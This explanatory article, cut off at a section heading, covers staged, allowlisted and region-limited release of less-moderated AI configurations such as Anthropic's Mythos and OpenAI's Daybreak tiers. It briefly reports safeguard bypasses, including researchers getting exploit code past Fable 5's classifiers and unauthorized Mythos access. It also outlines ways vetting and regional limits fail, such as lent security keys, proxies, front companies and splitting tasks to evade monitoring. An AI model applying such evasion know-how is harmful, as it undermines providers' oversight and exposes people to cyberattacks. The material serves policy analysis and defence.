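# Allowlists and regional limits as staged rollout for less-moderated AI model configurations

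## What a less-moderated configuration is and why its release is staged

A less-moderated configuration is a version of an AI model or service that refuses or filters less than the standard version in at least one subject area. AI companies offer such versions to customers whose legitimate work the standard version hinders. The companies rarely release them to everyone at once, and usually start with a few approved customers, sometimes only in certain regions or through certain services.

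Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, sold by the AI company Anthropic, are an example of this arrangement. They are the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit harmful output. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is more permissive in those subjects, and customers must apply and pass a check to use it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the current pair on November 9.

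The split began as a way to release a model that Anthropic had held back. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, through Project Glasswing, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A public version followed less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. It attributed the change to its new safety classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests or responses and flag, block or reroute those they classify as risky.

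Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, flagged requests in the apps went automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and users saw a notice naming the model that had answered. Anthropic's main programming interface instead blocked flagged requests and returned a reason code, unless the developer had opted in to the same fallback. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to err on the side of caution, and reported at launch that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

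The share diverted varies a good deal from that average by kind of work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall, which implies that roughly 15% of the tasks were diverted. In offensive security the share was close to 100%. When Anthropic ran Fable 5's cyber safeguards on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on a web browser's code engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The fallback model was also much less capable at this work. On a related test using the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

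*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends the design against complaints about needless fallbacks. It argues that an unrestricted Mythos was never on offer to the general public, so without this design users would get Opus all of the time instead of 5% of the time. This seems right for most users. The argument is much weaker for security teams, the kind of customer the less-moderated version is for, because they would get Opus for most of their offensive work either way.

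### The layers of moderation

Commercial AI services moderate their models in layers. In the innermost layer, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and this tendency becomes part of the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Safety classifiers run alongside the model, and output filters, which can be as simple as a list of forbidden words, check its responses before they reach the user. These two layers overlap, since a classifier that reads responses does the same job as an output filter. The provider also has written rules and acts against accounts that break them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes policy, training, testing and real-time enforcement as parts of one system.

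Fable 5's cyber classifier worked in two steps. A probe, a small detector attached to the model's internal activations (its numerical states while processing text), screened all traffic. Exchanges the probe flagged as suspicious went to a second AI model, and the classifier combined both results to decide whether to block the exchange. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

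Some layers are much easier to loosen than others. Trained refusals sit in the weights, so removing them generally takes a different version of the model. Anthropic has such versions for internal use. For part of its testing on biological and chemical weapons, it used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A classifier is a separate program, so a provider can switch it off for one account and leave it on for others. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, gives the absence of the new classifiers from Mythos 5 as the main practical difference.

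A less-moderated configuration therefore still has some safeguards. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which sets out how the company vets security professionals, keeps some activities off limits at every level of access, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It also warns approved users that the model may still refuse or block work they are allowed to do.

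When each subject has its own classifier, a provider can loosen the safeguards on one subject without changing the others. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a different configuration for biomedical researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place, so a virologist in that program could get help with a viral protein but not with an exploit. A provider can also loosen one subject for the general public. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an August update that cut biology-related fallbacks to a substitute model by about 85% in the company's tests. By then the substitute model could also differ by subject. The help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive security.

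### Who needs fewer safeguards

Demand for these configurations comes from dual use, where the same output can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A security team that has found a possible flaw in its company's software often needs a working exploit to show that the flaw is real and worth fixing quickly. An intruder needs the same exploit and might ask for it in the same words. Ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code or patching known problems, does not need special access, and Anthropic tells customers so. The blocks apply to tasks like validating exploits and testing a network by attacking it with the owner's permission.

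Other professions have a milder version of this problem. A media company may want a model to caption war footage or draft a violent scene for a television drama. A legal team may need an accurate summary of threatening messages or testimony about abuse, and softening the abusive parts would misrepresent the evidence. Filters handle such material badly because they judge content without its context. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, observed that technical filters may fail to distinguish sexual content from nonsexual nudity, or consensual material from non-consensual. Amazon, for example, addresses such needs by offering to adjust the moderation settings of its Nova models for approved customers.

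In all these cases, whether to answer a request depends on who is asking and what they will do with the result, and the text of the request doesn't establish either. A provider can make a classifier stricter, which produces more false positives (harmless requests that it blocks), or more lenient, which misses more misuse, but neither adjustment provides the missing information. Providers therefore look outside the conversation, to the customer's identity and the conditions of use.

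### Three limits and two purposes

Providers restrict a less-moderated configuration in three main ways. They can limit who uses it through an allowlist, which is a list of permitted customers, accounts or projects. They can limit it to certain cloud regions, the groups of data centers where requests are processed, which may be in a different country from the customer. Or they can limit it to certain inference products, the services through which customers call the model, such as a particular app, programming interface or pricing tier. Providers can combine these limits, so a customer's approval may work only through one service in one region.

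Such limits are meant to cap the harm that can occur while nobody yet knows how well the remaining safeguards work, and to gather evidence about misuse before more people get access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalog written for the drafters of AI safety standards, gives both reasons for what it calls gradual or incremental monitored release. A slow rollout leaves more time to notice vulnerabilities, and any that appear may do less damage than in a wider release. The catalog adds that while a provider hosts the system itself and only selected customers build on it, the provider can update it or shut it down with little disruption.

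The two purposes can conflict. Suppose that one customer in 10,000 would misuse a configuration. A release to 200 customers would then probably include no misusers, whereas a release to a million would include about a hundred. The lack of misusers makes the small release safe, but it also prevents the provider from learning about misuse. Vetting worsens the conflict because it aims to exclude the people whose behavior the provider would need to observe. A small release can still provide plenty of evidence on other matters, such as how often the remaining safeguards block approved work.

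Some limits exist for reasons other than safety, such as a shortage of computing capacity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in its subscription plans only until June 22, after which subscribers would need to buy usage credits. It promised to restore the model to the plans once capacity allowed. Limits can also be legal, as when a US export-control directive interrupted access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Sales motives are harder to establish. Anthropic's program for security professionals is closed to users of its free plan, which might be because Anthropic wants to sell subscriptions, because paying customers are easier to identify, or both.

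It helps to distinguish a provider's stated reason for a restriction from reasons that outsiders infer. Fable 5 carried an additional classifier for work on frontier AI development, such as designing specialized chips or the systems that train large models. Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Outsiders could reasonably infer a commercial motive, since the classifier also hinders Anthropic's rivals and a heading in the system card refers to "competitive use safeguards," but benefiting from a restriction does not establish why a company adopted it. The reason also affects when a limit loosens. A safety limit should loosen when there is evidence of safety, whereas new servers will loosen a capacity limit regardless of what has been learned about misuse.

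### From staged models to staged configurations

Staged AI release predates the current products. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. It said it was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Instead, it published the model in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and finally the full 1.5 billion. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the intervals gave OpenAI time to analyze risks and to use what it learned from the smaller models when making decisions about the larger ones. Four outside institutions studied the model in the meantime, including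 Cornell University, which examined how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation.

OpenAI found little misuse. People on public forums discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company saw no sign that they had written code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was weak, because the monitoring covered public discussion and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers do not plan in public. OpenAI also could not monitor how the model was used, since anyone who had downloaded a released version could run it privately. By the end of the staged release, the delay was becoming less useful because others had begun to replicate the model.

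In 2023 Irene Solaiman, that account's lead author, placed staged release on a six-level gradient: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted by the developer, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. She treated gating, or selecting who gets access, as a further choice that a developer can combine with hosted, cloud or downloadable access. She also recorded how gating fails. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its first hosted release, and approved users of any system can share their screens or passwords. Gating is more reliable when the developer hosts the model, because it can then revoke access.

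Each stage of GPT-2's release made a whole model available, with new capability. People outside OpenAI and its partners could not use the largest version at all until November 2019. Mythos Preview was in a similar position in April 2026. After June 9, the Glasswing partners instead had a less-moderated configuration of a model that the public could already use with more safeguards. ActuIA's *Same model, different safeguards* identifies the novelty as an explicit separation between the weights, the configuration applied when the model runs, and the rules on who may use it.

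Staging a configuration is in some respects easier than staging a new model. The provider already knows how the model performs on ordinary work and how often its classifiers trigger, so the trial can concentrate on what changes when one safeguard is removed. Access is also easier to withdraw, because a customer who loses Mythos can go back to Fable, whereas nobody could recall a downloaded copy of GPT-2. Fable's traffic can show how many people ask for exploit code, but the most useful evidence would be what those people do with a good answer. The traffic cannot show that because Fable did not answer the requests it flagged.

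Serving the same weights to everyone also creates a weakness that a closed model does not have, because an outsider can try to defeat the public version's classifiers and reach the restricted capability from there. When the public has no access, an outsider has to get past the allowlist or steal the weights. Fable 5's classifiers held up fairly well before launch. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty program produced no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks most or all forbidden tasks at once), although the UK's AI Security Institute found a way to get answers to single offensive questions within a few hours. Three days after release, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the government issued its export-control directive after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and, in one case, obtained code demonstrating how to exploit a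 flaw.

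## Approving customers

Customers get onto an allowlist by invitation, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners did, or by applying. In a trusted access program, the provider takes applications on an ongoing basis, vets the applicants and gives those it approves a less-moderated configuration. OpenAI has published detailed rules for its cybersecurity program, covering the process from the first form to the loss of access.

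### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started the program, under the name Trusted Access for Cyber, on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrated the dual-use problem with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code." OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used classifiers to detect suspicious activity, but warned that these measures could affect legitimate security work. Individuals could reduce the interference by verifying their identity. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only program.

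Ten weeks later, OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less, and offered it first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. In August it split the program, by then part of its Daybreak line of security products, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work such as code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity, for work such as building an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real.

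OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue made little difference because it switches off the separate classifiers but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. People whose job is exploiting vulnerabilities therefore need Red access. The test contained only the most sensitive kinds of request, so it is weak evidence of how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work.

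Eligibility narrows as the models become more permissive. OpenAI currently applies these rules:

| Access | Who may apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue for individuals | Adults on an eligible paid plan | Identity check, stricter login settings, a physical security key |
| Daybreak Blue for organizations | Enterprises and governments | Verification of the organization, OpenAI's review, activation by an administrator |
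| Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises | A separate eligibility decision, single sign-on |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Organizations that already have Red | Separate approval for the model, a verified security setup, a network address allowlist for API use by default |

OpenAI has tightened some rules. In August it described both tiers as available to approved individuals. It no longer takes individual applications for Red, though some individuals may still have it as an exception. GPT-6 Cyber, introduced in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* on November 5, added the extra level at the top.

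### What each step can establish

Applicants begin by stating their intended use. OpenAI asks organizations about their security capabilities, the defensive work they want to do and the workspace they expect to use. Its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, requires applicants to answer accurately and completely, and to be willing to provide more information even after they have access. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recommend a similar process. They argue that a provider should write a policy on which uses qualify, then ask each applicant for a statement to compare with it. They liken this to the way many universities require researchers to submit protocols for dual-use experiments.

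A statement of use cannot show that the applicant is telling the truth, since an intruder can describe routine penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses) about as well as a penetration tester can. The statement is more useful later, when the provider can compare it with the account's requests.

OpenAI next verifies the applicant's identity through Persona, an identity verification company. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, know-your-customer checks like those banks perform, and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Organizations go through an equivalent "Know Your Business" check. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona emails the contact named on the form, and OpenAI then runs its own checks on eligibility and suitability.

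Identity and business checks can establish that a person exists, is an adult and controls the account, or that a company is real, because passports and company registers exist independently of the applicant. No comparable record shows what an applicant intends to do with an exploit. A security tester's permission to attack a server is also hard to verify in advance, because it depends on the server's owner and changes from job to job. Many of those jobs will not exist yet when the tester applies.

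Past behavior is probably the closest substitute for evidence of intent. Shah and colleagues note that banks may examine a customer's earlier transactions and, for riskier customers, find out who ultimately owns the company and search the news for signs of crime. They suggest that AI developers could screen an applicant's earlier queries in the same way. A long, harmless history is better evidence than a well-written form because it takes more effort to fake. But this check doesn't work for new customers, who have no history, and a patient attacker could still build up a harmless record.

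OpenAI then decides based on factors that include the applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." Because of the last factor, two equally trustworthy applicants could get different answers if one of them protects more people. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval, and approval for Blue does not carry over to Red.

Approved customers accept terms of use that let them test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access, pass outsiders' requests through it or build it into a product for their own customers, since any of these would let people OpenAI has never checked use an approved account. The terms can't prevent such misuse, but they give OpenAI clear grounds to end access, and they deter an established firm more than someone who applied under a false name.

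The ban on customer-facing use has an official exception. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner program through which security companies, including Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, can use the models in products and services for their clients. Partners do not transfer their access to the models to clients. Depending on the work, safeguards can include a defined scope for each test, logging and human oversight. In practice, this makes partners responsible for some of the vetting, because they have to find out whether a client owns the systems it wants tested.

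The last step is to turn Daybreak on, because it is off by default even after approval. A workspace owner turns it on for particular users and groups, or an API organization owner turns it on for particular projects. In some products, users must also switch it on for their requests. Red customers must enforce single sign-on, where employees log in through the company's central account system, so the company can cut off a departing employee by closing one account. To check the setup, OpenAI suggests asking the model for a proof-of-concept exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and running the test only on a local machine.

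Activation determines which accounts and projects can use the configuration, but it gives OpenAI much less information about the people involved. OpenAI has vetted the organization but relies on an administrator there to assign roles to the right people.

### Keeping and losing access

Individual users must keep meeting some of the conditions after approval. OpenAI requires them to have an eligible paid plan, turn on a set of stricter login settings called Advanced Account Security, and have at least one physical security key that meets FIDO2, an industry standard for logging in without a password. Users who turn off the settings or no longer have a qualifying key can lose their approval. Even if they restore the settings, they have to verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI first set the deadline for getting a key at September 1, 2026, and later gave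 existing users until October 1.

A provider can check conditions like these automatically, but changes in the customer are harder to notice. If a vetted security firm is sold, its account may look the same even though different people are in charge. Shah and colleagues recommend watching for changes of ownership, sudden jumps in usage and connections from high-risk or sanctioned countries. They also recommend penalizing attempts to evade monitoring, citing an example from banking. When US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their transactions to stay below the threshold, so the law made this a crime. An AI provider's customer could likewise divide a forbidden task into requests that each look innocent.

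Providers could also give each approval an expiry date. Renewal would require both sides to review ownership, staff and intended use again, whereas an open-ended approval lasts until the provider notices a problem. Renewal also adds paperwork, which burdens small customers most. Approval that lasts for only one project would limit the risk further, but it suits a one-time audit better than a security team's daily work.

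### Approval at Microsoft and Anthropic

On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, all customers can adjust how severe content must be before a filter acts, but they need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Microsoft accepts such requests only from customers and partners that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible program. Customers use a separate form to request changes to abuse monitoring, the system that checks for misuse of the service. Some advanced models have stricter criteria for turning abuse monitoring off.

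An account team probably knows a lot about what its customer does, which may be more informative than a form and an ID check. However, companies generally assign account teams by how much a customer spends or might spend, so a small legal practice with an excellent reason to process violent evidence unfiltered may never get to make its case. OpenAI's rule that a purchase does not guarantee access addresses part of this problem, because a large customer can still fail the review.

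As of August, Anthropic offered reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models to organizations approved under its Cyber Verification Program and planned to add Mythos-class models, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Anthropic was also working with the US government to expand Project Glasswing for protectors of critical infrastructure who meet strict security requirements.

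Some customers can benefit from Mythos without this kind of vetting because they never get direct access to the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but users cannot ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access, and it does remove the most dangerous kind of output. However, a list of unpatched flaws can also help an attacker, who could scan a copy of an open-source program that a target relies on. A provider that offers only scan results therefore still has some reason to ask whose code it is scanning.

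Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. Vetting may be easier in this field because many researchers belong to a university or institute that can vouch for them and already reviews risky experiments. An independent security researcher often has no comparable institution to vouch for them. Companies that make synthetic DNA have experience with vetting customers, and Shah and colleagues note that US guidance recommends verifying that a customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community.

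Approval needs to specify which topics it covers, or a verified biologist could get access to everything in the subject. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides 542 test questions written by experts into three groups, according to who should get an answer. A model should answer 144 of them for anyone, because they concern harmless or widely known biology. Another 149 concern dual-use topics, such as general methods for engineering viruses, and a model should refuse them for the public but could answer them for verified researchers. The remaining 249 involve potentially catastrophic knowledge, such as how to evade the screening of DNA orders. Marshall and colleagues would withhold this even from ordinary verified scientists, with a possible exception for biosecurity specialists who need to test models and have passed additional vetting.

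### Why favor defenders

Supporters of giving defenders special access, or "differential access," argue that capable attackers do not depend entirely on the leading commercial models. Attackers can use somewhat less advanced open models, steal a better one or, in the case of some governments, build their own. If a provider refuses all dual-use requests, these attackers lose relatively little, while defenders lose a lot because they mostly obey the rules. Over time, attackers could have tools that defenders have never been able to practice against. Supporters therefore want providers to consider what defenders lose from a restriction as well as what attackers might gain from access.

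Supporters generally favor choosing defenders by how well they can use and protect a powerful tool and how many other people depend on their security. The maker of a major operating system does well on both, since one patch can protect hundreds of millions of devices. A water utility matters greatly to the people it serves but may have no security staff, so giving its supplier a better tool might help it more than giving it access to a model. Independent researchers are individually less critical, but together they find many of the flaws in the open-source software that larger companies use. Supporters also want access to narrow as models become more capable, from open access for modest capabilities to a handful of users for the most dangerous ones.

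Vetting customers is most useful when a model is clearly ahead of what attackers can get elsewhere but will not stay ahead for long. If attackers already had equally good tools, vetting would burden defenders without keeping much from anyone else. Defenders would have less need to hurry if attackers could never get such tools. OpenAI said in February that it expected many models with strong cyber capabilities to become widely available soon, including some that anyone can download.

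*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives a more general test for restricting a capability. It warns that a restriction can reduce legitimate use more than misuse, and considers restrictions justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. Advanced cyber capabilities plausibly meet the harm condition. Whether a trusted access program is well targeted depends on how often it approves the wrong people and rejects the right ones.

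### Where vetting can fail

The most direct way around vetting is to use someone else's approved account. Physical security keys protect well against remote theft because the secret that proves the user's identity stays on the device, where a fake login page cannot collect it. OpenAI does not count passkeys saved on phones or in password managers toward its physical key requirement, and it must be able to verify the key's model when the user registers it. But a key proves only that someone has it, so an approved user can still lend it to a friend, or log in and let the friend type.

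Organizations that call a model from their own software use API keys, which are strings of text that anyone can copy. With the network address allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber, the customer registers the internet addresses it will send requests from, and a thief who uses a copied key from any other address gets an error. An attacker who has broken into the customer's network can still send requests from a registered address, so the controls are weakest against skilled intruders, who are also the people most likely to want access.

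Limits on who can use a model have apparently failed at least once. According to a news story reposted on thevergetoday.pages.dev, a few unauthorized parties got access to Claude Mythos while Anthropic was sharing it only privately. The repost is a weak source, and it does not establish that faulty vetting was the cause.

A dishonest employee at an approved firm is harder to stop than a thief, because the employee's account, device and network address are all legitimate. Checking the company reveals nothing about this person, and their requests may not stand out, since their colleagues also write exploits. The customer's own supervision protects against this better than anything OpenAI learned from the application. Customers can reduce the risk by enabling Daybreak for fewer people and having someone review the work. OpenAI recommends naming the person who runs the first workflow and the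 person who reviews it, though two people with similar duties can miss the same things or collude.

False applications are another weakness. An attacker might use a stolen identity or set up a small consultancy with a website and a plausible list of services. OpenAI says on its application form that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, and that they work together with its other safeguards. The process can also fail without any deception. OpenAI recently corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologized for what it called its own error and invited the users to apply again under the current requirements, but did not promise that they would regain access.

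Stricter vetting reduces these risks but also rejects more honest applicants, sometimes many for each misuser it stops. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them intend misuse. A review that catches nine of the ten and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants will turn away about 500 honest people, or roughly 55 for every misuser it stops. That could be justified if one misuser might shut down a hospital network, and unjustified if the misuser could easily get the same help from another model.

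Rejections affect some applicants more than others. A researcher who works alone cannot apply for Red, even if a less experienced person at a large company can use it through an employer. Foreign applicants face further obstacles because Daybreak is not available in every region. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*, also reported in July that OpenAI was restricting access for higher-risk entities and jurisdictions. Some of these limits may be justified, because documents from some countries are harder to verify and sanctions can apply, but honest defenders in those places still get less help for reasons they cannot change.

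Rejected applicants have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed explanation would show dishonest applicants what to fix. But honest applicants with a misread document or an unusual employment history need the same explanation, and a provider that never hears from them will struggle to estimate how often it wrongly rejects people.

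### AI companies as gatekeepers

Vetting also gives AI companies power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that competitive advantage in the security industry used to come mostly from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By early June, Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. A security vendor left off the list could have to compete with rivals whose tools find flaws its own cannot.

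The companies have a further conflict of interest because they also sell security products. OpenAI offers Codex Security and Anthropic offers Claude Security, both of which find and help fix flaws in code. A startup with a competing scanner may have to ask a competitor for access to the best model. If rejected, it would have reason to wonder whether the decision was commercial, and without a published explanation or an appeal it would have no good way to find out. The conflict alone does not show that either company has rejected anyone for commercial reasons.

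OpenAI anticipated part of this objection in April. It wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves," and promised clear, objective criteria, including strong identity verification, with more automation over time. This is a reasonable answer for Blue, where an individual can largely see which conditions to meet. It is less convincing for Red and GPT-6 Cyber, because judging whether an applicant would strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem takes discretion, and automating that judgment would only make the discretion harder to question. Some discretion is unavoidable if critical defenders are to be favored, since someone has to decide which defenders are critical.

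Another reply is that the benefits spread beyond the customers who get access. A hospital does not need Daybreak Red if its security supplier has it, and both companies are trying to reach more defenders this way. OpenAI's *Daybreak* also advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. These measures help the public more than they help a competitor that is refused access. OpenAI's announced partners include IBM, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and a small vendor that competes with them gains nothing from their access. A customer who fails the review also cannot spend credits on the restricted model.

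Competition between providers offers some protection, since a firm that OpenAI rejects can apply to Anthropic. If other models catch up, the firm can eventually use one of those instead. These options help little when two companies are well ahead and apply similar criteria, or when a vendor loses its customers during the months of waiting.

A more ambitious reply is to give the decisions to a neutral staged release board, an idea that dates from 2021. The board would have no product of its own to protect, and it could publish its criteria and hear appeals. But it would have to work fast. OpenAI introduced four cyber-specific models between April and November 2026, so a board that took six months to approve customers for one of them would often finish after that model's successor had arrived.

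It might be more practical for an independent body to certify people and organizations, and for each provider to decide what a certificate allows. A freelance researcher could then prove their identity and record once instead of separately to every company. However, a mistaken refusal could exclude an applicant from every program, whereas someone wrongly rejected by one provider today can try another. A right of appeal would therefore matter even more than it does now.

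## Limiting by region

Even an approved customer may be able to use a less-moderated configuration only in certain places. Companies and governments use "region" to mean at least three things: the cloud region that processes a request, the country where the customer is legally based, and the location or nationality of the person using the model. Limiting one may do little to restrict the others.

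### One request, several countries

Suppose a provider offers a configuration only in its cloud region in Virginia and approves a security company registered in Portugal. One of the company's analysts, a Brazilian citizen working in Lisbon, asks an internal tool to test a suspected software flaw. The tool runs on a rented server in Ireland, which sends the request and the company's API key to the Virginia region's endpoint, the internet address where software submits requests. The provider's system checks that the key belongs to an approved account and that the configuration is available in Virginia. Both are true, so the model runs in Virginia and the analyst receives the answer in Lisbon.

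The request came from a Portuguese customer and a Brazilian user, American computers processed it, and the provider saw only an Irish network address. Nobody evaded the limit, which determined where the computation happened, and the Portuguese company could use the configuration about as easily as an American one. Similarly, Amazon's single-region offer for Nova does not by itself confine customers to the country where the data centers are.

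Offering a configuration in only one region can still discourage foreign customers. For example, a Portuguese hospital that has promised its patients to keep their data in the European Union cannot send their records to Virginia, even with the provider's approval.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction, when an American customer has users abroad. According to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, JPMorgan Chase cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models, as Goldman Sachs had already done. Both banks reportedly did so because of Anthropic's terms of use, and Anthropic's agreement with Goldman prohibits use in Greater China. A rule based only on the customer's home country would have given these employees access, since both banks are American.

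### How providers enforce each limit, and how it fails

A provider enforces a cloud-region limit by turning the configuration on only at one region's endpoint. A request to any other endpoint returns an error or an answer from the standard version. The limit is hard to evade because the other regions don't run the configuration. But it controls only which of the provider's machines run the configuration, and gives the provider no information about who is sending the requests.

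Cross-region routing complicates even this limit. When one region is busy, a cloud service may accept a request there and process it in another region with spare capacity. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds both offer such routing, with options to keep it within a larger area such as the European Union. If a provider has turned on a less-moderated configuration only in Virginia, a request routed to Oregon may fail or go through the standard filters. The provider can fix this by copying the setting to every region that might receive the request, but then the configuration is no longer limited to one region. It can also turn off routing for that configuration, though customers then have to wait when Virginia is busy.

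To limit customers by country, a provider relies on billing addresses, tax numbers and company registers. These records show fairly reliably where a company is registered, but they may not show who controls it. A foreign company can set up an American subsidiary, often quickly and legally, and apply in the subsidiary's name. Resellers cause a similar problem, because the provider has the reseller's records and may never see those of the company that uses the model.

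Checking who owns a customer closes part of this gap. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a rule restricting AI chip exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The data centers must investigate whether anyone from those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. An AI provider could apply the same test to its allowlist, although tracing owners through several holding companies takes time, and some countries keep ownership records secret.

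Providers usually locate a user by looking up the network address of the incoming request. A virtual private network or other proxy defeats this by passing traffic through a computer elsewhere, so the provider sees that computer's address. Providers can block the addresses of well-known proxy services, but some proxies run on ordinary home connections, and many honest employees connect through a company network in another country. Even OpenAI's network address allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber does not show where an approved customer's employee is.

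Nationality is harder still to verify, because a network address doesn't show it. A provider can check a passport when an individual signs up, but a business customer usually manages its own staff accounts, and the provider may not know who the staff are. A passport isn't always enough either, because US export rules generally treat lawful permanent residents like citizens.

People can also reach a model without logging in. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig for companies affected by the June order, warns about internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents that call a model in the background. Some software also switches to the newest model automatically. A company might therefore give its foreign staff access to a restricted model without anyone deciding to, and it would have to trace every such connection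 to rule this out.

### Why a provider might offer only one region

Keeping a configuration in one region has some practical advantages. The provider's lawyers can concentrate on one country's rules about storing and processing data. Its support staff can work closely with the engineers who run that region. If something goes wrong, the provider can switch the configuration off in one place, with less risk that a forgotten copy keeps running elsewhere.

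These advantages are inferred from how cloud services work, not from reasons providers have given, and some are smaller than they look. Using one region does not put every customer under the same law, because the Portuguese company using the Virginia region must still obey Portuguese and EU law, and the provider may have duties under EU law when it serves customers in Portugal. Support staff in Virginia will also be asleep for much of the Portuguese working day. The single off switch is more useful, although a provider with good central controls can turn off many regions at once. Restarting a service can be slower when several companies host it. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it started with its own services and promised to follow on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as it could.

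The geographic reasons providers have given concern governments and foreign misuse. Anthropic cited a legal order when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At the models' launch, it had also described large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries. However, it gave these attempts as the reason for a classifier and made Fable 5 available everywhere.

### The order of June 2026

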